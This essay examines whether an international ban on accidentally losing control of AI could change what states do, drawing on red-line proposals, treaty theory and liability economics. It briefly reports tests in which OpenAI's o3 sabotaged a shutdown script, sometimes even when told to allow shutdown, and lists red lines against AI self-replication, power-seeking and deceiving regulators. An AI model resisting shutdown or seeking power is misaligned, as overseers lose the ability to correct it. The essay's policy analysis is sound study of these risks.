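# Banning accidental loss of control of AI: whether a prohibition on an outcome no state intends can constrain anyone

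## What a ban on losing control of AI would say

An international ban on losing control of artificial intelligence (AI) is one of several limits, or red lines, that scientists, campaigners and some political leaders have proposed for the most capable AI systems since 2024. Most arms control prohibitions cover things a state might want to do, such as making nerve gas or testing a warhead, but this one would forbid an accident, since no government wants AI systems that it can neither direct nor switch off. Whether such a ban could change what anyone does depends heavily on its wording, and the current proposals differ more than their shared label suggests.

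### Loss of control and red lines

Loss of control means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This is close to the definition in the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), which applies methods from accident engineering to AI. The report series has unusual standing because governments commissioned it. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the current edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

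The second half of the definition seems to have shifted between the two editions. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarizes the 2026 definition as at least one system operating beyond anyone's control, where regaining control can be expensive or even impossible. A system that engineers recovered after months of ruinously expensive work would count under that wording, but under the 2025 wording it would count only if nobody could see at the time how to recover it. The difference is tolerable in research, but it would be a problem for a lawyer who had to decide whether a state had broken a treaty.

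The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which Barrett and colleagues also quote, uses a broader standard, covering risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A model that ignored one shutdown command in fifty would arguably meet that standard, though hardly anyone would describe it as beyond all control.

People who agree on a definition may still picture different events. Barrett and colleagues found that some researchers worried about a powerful system breaking out of a developer's laboratory, and others about societies gradually coming to depend on AI so much that people decide very little. They also report a distinction between active loss of control, in which a system works against its overseers, and passive loss of control, in which the overseers stop overseeing. The passive kind would be awkward to forbid, since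 it may have no specific date and no single culprit. Somebody might also let a system loose on purpose. Loss of control is accidental when nobody in the responsible company or government meant it to happen.

According to Computer Weekly, the 2026 edition judged that AI systems were not yet capable of causing loss-of-control scenarios as of February 2026. It also found too little evidence to tell when or how that would change.

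A red line is an agreed limit on what AI may do, what people may use it for or what they may build it to do. Its supporters mean it to hold without exception, whereas ordinary regulation usually weighs risks against benefits and settles on a compromise. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, also calls for developers to prove in advance that a system will stay within the line. The reasoning is that fines and lawsuits apply after the event and cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of control.

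### Bans on uses, capabilities and outcomes

Some red lines forbid a use of AI, such as a rule that governments may not give AI systems the authority to launch nuclear weapons, however capable or well-behaved the systems are. Other red lines forbid a capability. If a rule forbids building AI systems that can copy themselves without permission, a developer breaks it by building such a system, even if the system never makes a copy.

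An outcome ban forbids a result, whatever caused it and whether or not anyone intended it. A rule that no state may lose control of its AI is an outcome ban. A state could break it through carelessness, a fault that no test would have caught, or a contractor's mistake.

Campaigners for red lines usually divide them into uses and "behaviours" instead. The article on the OECD's site illustrates the difference with public surveillance. A ban on the use forbids the deployer to ask a system to track people in the street, though the system may still be able to do it. A ban on the behaviour requires the developer to build a system that will not track people even when a user instructs it to for a legitimate reason.

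That is a useful distinction, but "behaviour" covers both what a system can do and what it does. An evaluator can test for a capability before release, but people may discover an unwanted action only after the system has taken it. If nobody told the system to act, then from the government's point of view the action is just something that happened. A red line on behaviour can therefore be a ban on a capability or a ban on an outcome, often depending on a single verb.

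### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

The first prominent list came out of the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brought Chinese and Western scientists together in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, took part. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists then presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who received it enthusiastically.

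IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five lines. Two of them, on help with weapons of mass destruction and on autonomous cyberattacks, deal with particular kinds of damage. The other three bear more directly on control:

- Unless a human explicitly approves and assists, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as copying.
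- No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

To support these lines, the scientists wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found their domestic rules up to standard, and developers would have to show that their systems would not cross a line. The scientists also asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

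The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed on 22 September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly's high-level week. The French Center for AI Safety started it with two partner organisations, and more than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates. They urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines and make them operational, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

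The Call itself does not specify any red lines. The campaign offers examples separately but stresses that it endorses none of them, since diplomats and scientists would have to settle the wording. Two of the examples concern control. One would prohibit developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This is looser than the Beijing version because it requires only human approval, while the Beijing version requires a human to assist as well.

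The other example, the termination principle, would prohibit developing AI systems that "cannot be immediately terminated if meaningful human control over them is lost". The campaign adapted it from the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 civil-society document. As the campaign describes the original, it obliges people to shut a system down once they can no longer ensure meaningful control. The Call's version applies much earlier, when someone decides what to build.

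The organisers put control at the centre partly because more people would sign a text worded that way. When a reader of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* announcement on the forum LessWrong regretted that the text never mentions human extinction, the organisers answered that the word would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing. They said policymakers found "losing meaningful human control" more concrete, and that it covered the step before most of the worst scenarios.

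### What became of the deadline

The campaign outlined steps through the end of 2026. States would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would produce a clear and verifiable set in July. By December, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them. Even if every step had succeeded, treaty talks would only have started, far short of the working, enforceable agreement the signatories had asked for.

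The Dialogue convened. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) previewed two days of talks in Geneva from 6 July among governments, companies, academics and civil society. In its own account of progress, from around the same time, the campaign reported six workshops and contacts with diplomats from over twenty countries, but no text that governments had agreed. Loss of control came up at every workshop, among the same six areas of unacceptable risk.

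On 22 September 2026, exactly a year after the launch, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission issued a joint call on frontier AI, the most advanced systems. They asked for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The same day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI (Stan, 2026, *'Always under human control'*).

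Two months later there was still no agreement. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). This in effect moves the target to late 2027. The requests have also changed, though none of them is a prohibition. The 21 leaders had asked for testing, while Guterres spoke of a shared understanding of the risks, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and openness about serious incidents and near misses (events that could have ended in disaster but did not).

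### What the United States and China have said

Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so these two governments' statements matter more than most. Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both affirmed a need to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese readout, reproduced in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, has the same sentence but with "stressed" instead of "affirmed".

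The presidents' statement is a narrow red line on one use of AI, covering a single decision that each government already reserves for itself. The Global Call's organisers cite it as an agreement that AI should never make decisions over the use of nuclear weapons, but the presidents jointly affirmed only a need for human control, in a press readout that imposed no duties. Still, both sides published it as a shared position.

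The statement of September 2026 is much broader and has weaker standing. The Chinese readout of the White House talks on 24 September includes the sentence "AI must be kept under human control". The full text, posted by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone as *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), places it among Xi's own remarks. Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) also reports Xi telling Trump that the two sides should maintain human control over AI technologies. The Chinese readout records Trump replying that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate on it, but it records no remark from him about control.

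The White House announcement doesn't include it either. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, describes the White House fact sheet as covering a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. Hours before the meeting, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, reads the September sentence as an echo of the 2024 agreement. The vocabulary is the same, but in 2024 two presidents endorsed a limit on one use of AI, while in 2026 one president stated an aim for all AI without saying who must achieve it or how.

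### Four model clauses

A treaty could turn that aim into very different obligations. The four clauses below illustrate this, and none comes from an actual treaty or draft. In them, a "party" is a state that has joined the treaty.

- **(A)** No party shall lose control of its AI.
- **(B)** Each party shall take stated precautions against loss of control.
- **(C)** Each party shall report incidents to the other parties.
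- **(D)** No party shall build AI systems of a stated kind.

Clause A is an outcome ban. Clause B is a precaution duty, which requires specified steps to make a bad outcome less likely, such as testing a system before release. Clause C is a reporting duty, which requires a state or developer to tell others about an incident or a near miss. Clause D is a development limit, which bans or caps building certain systems because they could lead to the bad outcome. One treaty could contain all four.

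The four clauses differ in what would count as a breach. A party breaks clause A only when control has been lost. It breaks clause B by skipping a test, even if nothing else goes wrong, and clause D by building the system, even if the system never causes trouble. A party can break clause C only if there is an event to report, though a small one may be enough. The clauses also differ in how much the negotiators must settle beforehand. The word "stated" in B and D refers to a list that somebody has to write and that the parties will argue over. Clause A needs no list, so it is by far the easiest of the four to sign.

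Xi's sentence is closest to clause A, as is the appeal from participants at the Barbados summit. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said they urged an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The 21 leaders' mandatory testing and Beijing's registration and proof requirements belong under clause B. Guterres's request for openness about incidents is closest to clause C.

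Many proposals described as red lines on loss of control, however, are already of type D. The Call's line on self-replication forbids developing a kind of system. So does its termination principle, which assumes that control may fail and forbids systems that nobody could then stop. Under the definition of loss of control, this protects the path to regaining it. The Beijing line on copying concerns what systems "should be able to" do, and the meeting's organisers summarised the whole set as a prohibition on developing systems with the listed abilities. Whether limits on capabilities can work is a separate question, but they clearly forbid developers to build certain systems.

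The Beijing line on power-seeking fits that summary badly. It forbids a system to "take actions", which no engineer or minister need have ordered or foreseen. The article on the OECD's site concedes that "unduly" is hard to test, since a system gathering computing power for a harmless task might look much the same as one gathering it for its own ends. It suggests forbidding, more specifically, any action that leaves the system with substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future. That would make a violation easier to recognise, but the machine would still be the one committing it, and a state bound by the line would be answering for an outcome, as under clause A.

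## The objection that such a ban constrains nothing

Clause A, under which no party shall lose control of its AI, can look like a law against having accidents. Nobody plans a car crash, and if a parliament simply made crashes illegal, most people would drive exactly as they did before. Critics of AI treaties have made parts of this case separately, often about other proposals. The version below is a reconstruction that puts the parts together:

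1. No government wants to lose control of its AI, so every government will try to avoid it with or without a treaty.
2. A rule constrains a government only if the government acts differently because of it.
3. A government does not decide to have an accident, so a rule against accidental loss of control gives it no action to refrain from.
4. Nobody can establish a breach until control has gone, and by then it is too late for the rule to help.
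5. Therefore a ban on accidental loss of control constrains nothing.

Premises 1, 3 and 4 are separate arguments, about motive, conduct and timing respectively. All three rely on premise 2, but someone could accept any one of them and reject the others.

Supporters of international agreement use premise 1 too. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, writes that no responsible country wants to unleash catastrophic risk, and that this shared instinct for self-preservation may make cooperation possible. Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, adds that states with very different world views have worked together before, for instance on the ozone layer and infectious disease. An objector could agree with all of this and still argue that governments that already want the same thing will easily sign a text about it, but that signing may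 not change much.

### No motive to restrain

The depth of an agreement is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) defined the term this way in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, during a dispute over why states obey treaties. The scholars they call the managerial school had found that states mostly comply with little enforcement, and concluded that treaties need better information, help for poorer members and ways of settling disputes much more than they need punishments.

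Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but not the conclusion. States choose which treaties to make, and Downs and colleagues think most treaties ask for only modest changes, so good compliance is no surprise. They compare the managerial school to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 percent less than before, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The two groups make about equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that her own orchestras may have switched to easier music.

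Some famous arms control agreements seem to have required little of the states that signed them, by this standard. The interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for land-based long-range missiles. The United States was building none, and the Soviet Union could finish the ones it had started. Both could add missiles on submarines. The follow-up treaty, SALT II, did require cuts in launchers and bombers, but it left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Downs and colleagues make a similar point about the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, one of the successes Greminger has in mind. Most of the early cuts in emissions came before states had ratified it.

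Clause A seems to have even less depth than these. If every government is already doing its best to keep control of AI, the clause requires nothing further, and we could not infer from years of perfect compliance whether it had worked.

But measuring depth is difficult because nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation at signing or from the trend in earlier years, and admit that both methods are crude. The treaties that cut nuclear and conventional forces at the end of the Cold War look deep on either measure, but the Soviet political system that would have kept building the weapons had disappeared. The estimate would be even harder for AI, since developers' safety practices are recent and may change quickly without a treaty.

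The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner are similarly sceptical about customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow out of a sense of obligation. In *A Theory of Customary International Law* they examine neutrality, diplomatic immunity, maritime jurisdiction and the capture of ships in wartime. They find that most of the supposed rules reflect only a coincidence of interest, in which each state did what suited it and the result looked like obedience. They attribute the rest to coercion, or to repeated dealings between two states, each of which stood to lose if the other stopped cooperating.

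Goldsmith and Posner later wrote a book that was pessimistic about international law in general. Guzman (2006), in *The Promise of International Law*, accepts the book's assumption that states are rational but argues that international law can still constrain them in important ways. If that is right, the self-interest of the states that signed a rule is not enough reason to dismiss it, and one has to ask what that particular rule would lead them to do.

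Lonergan finds that the AI dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 would not restrain innovation on either side or change the balance of AI power between the two countries. They also have no means of enforcement or verification, so they are not arms control. This finding is close to a judgment that the two measures have no depth, though Lonergan does not extend it to red lines.

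Lonergan still sees value in such declarations as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that let rivals see more of what the other is doing and so make accidental escalation less likely. Downs and colleagues likewise say that there is nothing wrong with a shallow agreement in itself. A declaration with no depth might start a discussion or make a stricter rule easier to agree on later, but its supporters should not count it as a limit on anyone.

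Some opponents of AI treaties make almost the reverse complaint. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to sign an agreement and then cheat, while American law forces American companies to comply. They think inspectors would have little to look at, since the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, also expect states to break their commitments when their security or prosperity is at stake.

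A government has a reason to cheat only on a rule that is a burden to follow. A critic who says both that the ban constrains nothing and that governments will cheat on it must therefore have two different clauses in mind. Together, the complaints still pose a dilemma for the people drafting a treaty, because a vague clause does nothing and making it more demanding gives governments a reason to cheat.

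Downs and colleagues illustrate the second half of the dilemma with a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without an agreement. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5 percent holds if each country punishes cheating with two periods of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as cuts deepen. The figures depend on the model's assumptions and have no bearing on AI, but the general result that more demanding treaties need more enforcement probably applies.

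### No act to refrain from

Even a government that badly wanted to obey clause A might not know what to do, because a ban on accidents, unlike a ban on nerve gas, does not specify an activity to avoid.

McBride and Thierer come closest to making this argument about AI, though they discuss safety and "alignment" (making AI systems act in line with human values) and do not mention a ban on losing control. They ask what it would mean to make AI "safe" or "fair" and who would decide. By contrast, they say, treaties on nuclear weapons had the clear goal of stopping the weapons from spreading and preventing their unjustified use. Loss of control is a narrower idea than safety, but a government that promised to avoid it would still have to work out what to do in practice.

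Legal philosophers have long studied rules of this kind, mostly in cases where one private person injures another. *Obligations and Outcomes in the Law of Torts* (Gardner 2001) distinguishes obligations to try from obligations to succeed. Whether someone has met an obligation to succeed depends only on whether they bring about the required result, while meeting an obligation to try depends only on the steps they take.

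An obligation to succeed can produce odd results. Gardner imagines a drunk driver who drives wildly past a pedestrian. If the pedestrian does not step off the pavement, the driver has met an obligation not to injure anyone. Someone who spends all day wrapping a person in cotton wool to protect them has failed to meet the same obligation if the cotton wool sets off an allergy that nobody had ever seen before.

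Clause A is an obligation to succeed, while clause B, on precautions, is an obligation to try. The no-act argument is therefore right that clause A describes no conduct.

Clause A could still be meaningful as law, because courts already apply rules that depend on results. Goldberg and Zipursky (2024), in *Trying and Succeeding*, discuss a similar distinction by the legal scholar Stephen Smith, who counts the duty not to trespass as a duty to succeed. Trespass is an easier case, since a trespasser walks onto the land, while a government may lose control of an AI system without taking any particular action at the time.

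People can also work backwards from a result to the conduct that makes it more likely. On Gardner's account, an obligation not to injure someone may create a further obligation to take care, but only as long as the care helps. How much it helps depends on the activity. A tightrope walker should place each foot carefully, whereas someone crossing hot coals should probably keep moving. Too much care can even backfire, as it does with overcautious drivers. Governments that had signed clause A would each have to judge how much care helps with AI, and they could reach very different answers in good faith.

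The one reliable way for a state to comply with clause A is to ensure that neither it nor anyone under its authority builds AI, because it cannot lose control of AI they have not built. Gardner makes a similar point about people who blast rock or process chemicals, who can avoid strict liability, which is liability regardless of how careful they were, by giving up the activity. Taken seriously, then, clause A does give states something to refrain from, though few governments that signed it would think they had promised to stop building AI. A treaty meant to have that effect would be clearer if it used clause D, the development limit.

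The philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked what we can fairly expect of people who cause harm without thinking. In a passage quoted in Greenberg's *But What Does that Say About Me?*, somebody carelessly breaks a vase and offers the excuse "I just didn't think". Hart believed that most people would find the reply "But you should have thought" justified in ordinary circumstances. His test is whether the person had the normal physical and mental capacities to do what the law requires, and a fair opportunity to use them. In a companion passage, quoted in Lacey's *Responsibility without Consciousness* (2015), he makes an exception for people who could not have done what they failed to do.

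Most governments with advanced AI developers could ask what might go wrong and check whether anyone was guarding against it, so "We never meant to lose control" would be a poor excuse from a government that had not asked. Greenberg argues that Hart's account is incomplete, because a person may fail to use a capacity without showing ill will or lack of concern, and blame then seems out of place. This may matter less between governments, where rules often aim to fix a problem rather than punish anybody. In any case, Hart gives a reason to require thought and care, which supports an obligation to try, but clause A is not an obligation of that kind.

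The law of negligence combines the two kinds of obligation. As Gardner explains, a person commits the civil wrong of negligence only by being careless and also causing an injury. A treaty could copy this by providing that no party shall lose control of its AI through lack of reasonable care. Such a clause would be easier to keep than either A or B, since a party could comply by being careful or by being lucky. It would also let a government know in advance how to comply, which clause A does not. But somebody would still have to decide what care was reasonable, so the parties would again have to argue over a list of precautions, which clause A had allowed them to avoid.

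### Too late to help

The timing argument comes from *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (Hernández, 2025). Katalina Hernández, a lawyer who works on AI safety, was criticizing proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most mental work, rather than writing about loss of control as such. The proposals she criticizes define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction. She argues that if a rule covers only what ends in extinction, nobody can apply it until the damage is done, and by then nobody is left to enforce it.

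Hernández wants the law to apply earlier, as it does in other fields. European regulators can fine a company for inadequate data security even without a deliberate breach. American export law makes it an offence to supply restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended. She proposes that an AGI ban likewise cover the dangerous capabilities that come before a catastrophe, which would make the ban a limit on development.

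Another of her examples, European product liability law, fits less well. As she describes it, a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took all possible care. The rule concerns how the product turned out, much like Gardner's obligation to succeed. It can work because the manufacturer, the customers and the courts normally still exist after a product proves faulty. The example shows that a strict rule can work, but not that it has to apply before the harm.

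She also worries about how governments would draft a ban. The EU's AI Act prohibits certain practices, such as social scoring, in which authorities or companies rate people by their behaviour. But Hernández points out that a company may still build such a system internally, and that enforcement consists mainly of fines once the system is in use. She expects that if an AGI ban followed that pattern, companies would treat the fines as a cost of doing business.

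Her argument applies better to clause A than to some of the proposals she had in mind. A ban on systems that *could* lead to extinction might, in principle, apply before anything happened, if a regulator could show that a particular system was dangerous enough, though that would be hard to prove. Clause A omits the word "could", so even proof of danger would not establish a breach.

Loss of control need not be as final as extinction, since the 2026 definition also covers cases where regaining control is possible but expensive. After such an accident, the other parties could still demand compensation or impose penalties, and that prospect might make a government more careful beforehand. Laws against murder also apply only after someone has died, and few people think them pointless for that reason. The timing argument is therefore fairly weak for smaller accidents and strongest for irreversible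 loss of control, which is the main reason for wanting a red line.

Gardner discusses the related complaint that, under strict liability, people cannot know whether they will be liable until they see how their actions turn out, when it is too late to reconsider. That complaint is about fairness to those who must obey the rule, while Hernández is concerned about everyone else. A government might reasonably hesitate to sign clause A because it seems unfair to those it binds, and also regard it as poor protection for everyone else.

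### Accepting the risk of an unwanted outcome

The comparison with a ban on accidents makes premise 1 look stronger than it is. Countries try to prevent car crashes by banning drunk driving and speeding. These bans are necessary because many people who don't want to crash still drive drunk or speed.

A person intends an outcome if they aim at it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. They accept the risk of an outcome if they go ahead knowing that it might happen. A simple test of the difference is whether their plan fails if the outcome never occurs. A drunk driver's plan to get home succeeds without a crash, so the driver did not intend to crash, but may well have accepted the risk to avoid paying for a taxi.

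Governments can do the same with AI. Greminger quotes President Trump telling reporters in July 2026 that "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period". A leader who believes this has a reason to accept some risk of losing control to stay ahead, even if he would much rather avoid it. Greminger himself makes the compatible claims that great powers and powerful companies want to exploit AI for their own advantage and that no responsible country wants a catastrophe.

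Governments also can't easily claim that the danger never occurred to them. Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose AI arms control, report 2025 tests of OpenAI's o3 model by the research group Palisade. The model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still got around the script in 7 of 100. The tests were contrived, the model is now old, and the results don't show that any system has escaped control. But they mean that a government that allows development to continue without further precautions is taking a risk it has already been told about.

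Some legal scholars who are reluctant to punish carelessness would still punish knowing risk-taking. *Responsibility for Unintended Consequences* argues against Hart that thoughtlessness alone should not make anyone a criminal, but it accepts criminal liability for people who knew they were risking the forbidden result. On this view, a knowing risk-taker has made a choice that the law can address, even if they hoped nothing would happen.

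This answers the no-motive argument in its general form. Premise 1 assumes that because no government wants to lose control, each will do everything worth doing to prevent it. But precautions take money and time, and a government may stop adding them well before other countries would want it to, particularly if those countries would share the harm. In Goldsmith and Posner's terms, states may have a coincidence of interest in avoiding the accident but a conflict over how much each should give up to avoid it. A treaty could therefore have depth if it made governments more careful than they would otherwise be. But the fact that a better treaty could have depth does not show that clause A or clause B does. If the parties filled clause B with tests that their developers were already running, it would be as shallow as the SALT launcher freeze.

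The no-act argument is still partly right. People decide to train a powerful system, release it and connect it to other systems, so negotiators can write rules about the risks involved. But Clause A contains no such rules. Each government would decide for itself how much risk was acceptable, and an outsider who disagreed could cite nothing in the treaty to settle the matter.

None of this answers the timing argument. Suppose a government knowingly allowed a developer to run a one-in-ten risk of losing control, and nothing went wrong. The government would have complied with clause A throughout, so the other parties would have had no breach to complain about, even if they had known about the risk from the start.

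## When a rule against an accident changes how much care is taken

A government that expects to pay for an accident has an incentive to be careful beforehand. Since the early 1970s, economists have studied how strong this kind of incentive is, mostly for drivers and factories. Their standard model starts from the fact that people who don't want an accident still decide how much to spend on avoiding one.

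*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) sets out the simplest model. Someone spends x on care, and an accident that does harm h happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The socially best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h. Beyond that level, extra care costs more than the harm it prevents. If the person choosing must pay for all the harm, they face the same sum and will pick the best level out of self-interest.

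A government deciding how strictly to control its AI developers faces a slightly longer sum:

c(x) + p(x)(sH + F)

The government picks the level of care, x, that minimizes c(x) + p(x)(sH + F). The cost of that care is c(x), the chance of losing control is p(x), and H is the total harm if that happens. The government's own country suffers only a share of the harm, s. F is the penalty that other states impose after the accident.

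### An example with three levels of care

In this invented example, low care costs nothing and leaves a 10 percent chance of an accident. Medium care costs $3 billion and leaves a 5 percent chance, and high care costs $8 billion and leaves a 2 percent chance. An accident would do $200 billion of harm, a quarter of it in the government's own country.

With no rule, the government picks low care, because a 10 percent chance of losing 50 is an expected cost of 5, against 5.5 for medium care and 9 for high care. The order reverses for the world as a whole, for which low care costs 20, medium care 13 and high care 12. The government doesn't want an accident, but it won't spend 8 on precautions that mostly protect other people.

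The table gives the government's expected cost under this and several other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Low care | Medium care | High care | Government picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5 | 5.5 | 9 | Low |
| Penalty of 150 after an accident | 20 | 13 | 12 | High |
| Same penalty, but the government can pay only 20 | 7 | 6.5 | 9.4 | Medium |
| No penalty for the accident, but 30 for each near miss | 20 | 13 | 12 | High |
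| Penalty of 150, but the government thinks the risk is a tenth of what it is | 2 | 4 | 8.4 | Low |

The penalty of 150 equals the harm that falls abroad, so the government now stands to lose as much from an accident as the whole world does. With this penalty, clause A changes what the government does even though it mentions no precautions, because the government can work out for itself which ones are worth taking.

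An outcome penalty has some advantages over a list of precautions. Shavell points out that a court applying it needs to observe only the harm, while a court judging carelessness must also know how much care was best and how much the defendant took. Some kinds of care are nearly impossible to check, such as how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror, but a driver who must pay for every crash has a reason to look anyway.

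The effect depends heavily on the size of the penalty, though. In the example, a penalty below 10 changes nothing, one between 10 and about 117 produces medium care, and only a larger one produces high care. The threshold for high care is so high because moving from medium to high care makes an accident only three percentage points less likely, which reduces the government's expected penalty very little. If the only sanction for breaking clause A were a round of diplomatic protests, most governments would probably treat it as a penalty below 10.

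An outcome penalty can also affect whether a government goes ahead with a project. Suppose that an AI project is worth 10 to a government. With the penalty of 150, the government would expect to lose at least 12, so it would drop the project. If the treaty punished only governments that took less than high care, it would expect to lose only 9 (8 on care and 1 from harm at home). It would then go ahead, even though the world as a whole would lose more than it gained. Shavell shows that penalizing only carelessness generally has this weakness, because people then do too much of a dangerous activity, however carefully they do it. Clause B, on precautions, would have the same weakness if even careful development were too risky.

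### Penalties that nobody can collect

A penalty influences a decision only up to the amount the wrongdoer expects to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 in assets, who will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. Likewise, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage and spend too little on making it safe.

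In the example, a government that could pay no more than 20 would choose medium care, however much it owed under the treaty. If losing control left nobody able to demand payment, the expected penalty would be zero and the government would go back to low care, so Hernández's timing argument is right about this case.

Shavell finds that the problem is less severe when the penalty applies only to the careless, because taking proper care then removes the risk of paying instead of just reducing it. Suppose the government in the example could pay at most 80. It would choose medium care if it had to pay after any accident, but high care if it had to pay only when it had taken less than high care. In the second case, any penalty above 70 would be enough. This is a reason to replace clause A with one that forbids losing control through lack of reasonable care. Neither clause would help if nobody could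 collect a penalty.

### Charging for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that most of the expected harm from AI probably lies in cases where nobody could enforce an award of damages. Humanity might be extinct, or the harm might far exceed what the company and its insurers could pay. He therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, in smaller cases that show a risk of something much worse, so that the company in effect pays for the possible catastrophe in advance, while it still can.

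American law would have to change first. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes.

The fourth row of the table applies the idea to a treaty. Suppose near misses are five times as common as accidents, so the chance of one is 50 percent under low care, 25 percent under medium care and 10 percent under high care. If each near miss costs the government 30, the expected charge is the same as under a collectable penalty of 150 for an accident. The government chooses high care, though it will never pay anything for the accident itself.

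This works only if governments expect near misses to come before the disaster. Weil concedes, in a reply to a reader, that the scheme wouldn't work very well if decision-makers thought such warnings were rare. AI companies have had some incidents that might count as near misses. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins at third parties by internal models. But nobody knows how many near misses would precede a real loss of control.

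A charge for near misses works only if the steps that prevent them also prevent the disaster. Suppose the government could spend 2 on a quick fix that cut the chance of a near miss from 50 percent to 5 percent but left the chance of a disaster at 10 percent. Its expected cost would be 8.5, compared with 12 for high care, so it would choose the fix. Weil recognizes this problem too, and wants the charge to depend heavily on how closely the small harm and the catastrophe are linked. Working out that link would be hard for a court and probably harder for an assembly of diplomats. Governments could also avoid the charge by hiding their near misses, which is a problem for any duty to report them.

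Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should have a smaller role, mostly filling gaps until regulators are ready. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with the main problem. In the model's terms, the dispute is over whether to put a price on the harm and let developers find the precautions, or have a regulator choose them. The answer depends partly on whether developers or regulators understand the risk better.

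### Governments that would take care anyway

The objection that a ban on accidents constrains nothing is correct for some governments. If all the harm in the example fell at home, the government would face the full 200 without any treaty and would choose high care. A penalty would be redundant, and the rule would have no depth.

The same is true when the harm is very large. If the total harm were 2,000 instead of 200, the government's quarter would be 500, and it would again choose high care without a rule. It does so whenever its own loss from an accident would be more than about 167. A government that could choose among more levels of care would still take somewhat less care than was best for the world, as long as some of the harm fell on others.

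*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, so a country that understood this would have no incentive to rush ahead. Even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has not used them against its enemies. On this view, people who expect governments to cheat must be imagining leaders who see, say, a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone.

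Yudkowsky and Soares still want a treaty, with monitoring and enforcement, because some leaders may fail to understand the danger. If they are right about the danger, a ban would strongly affect governments that are badly informed about it and have little effect on the rest.

### Governments that underestimate the risk

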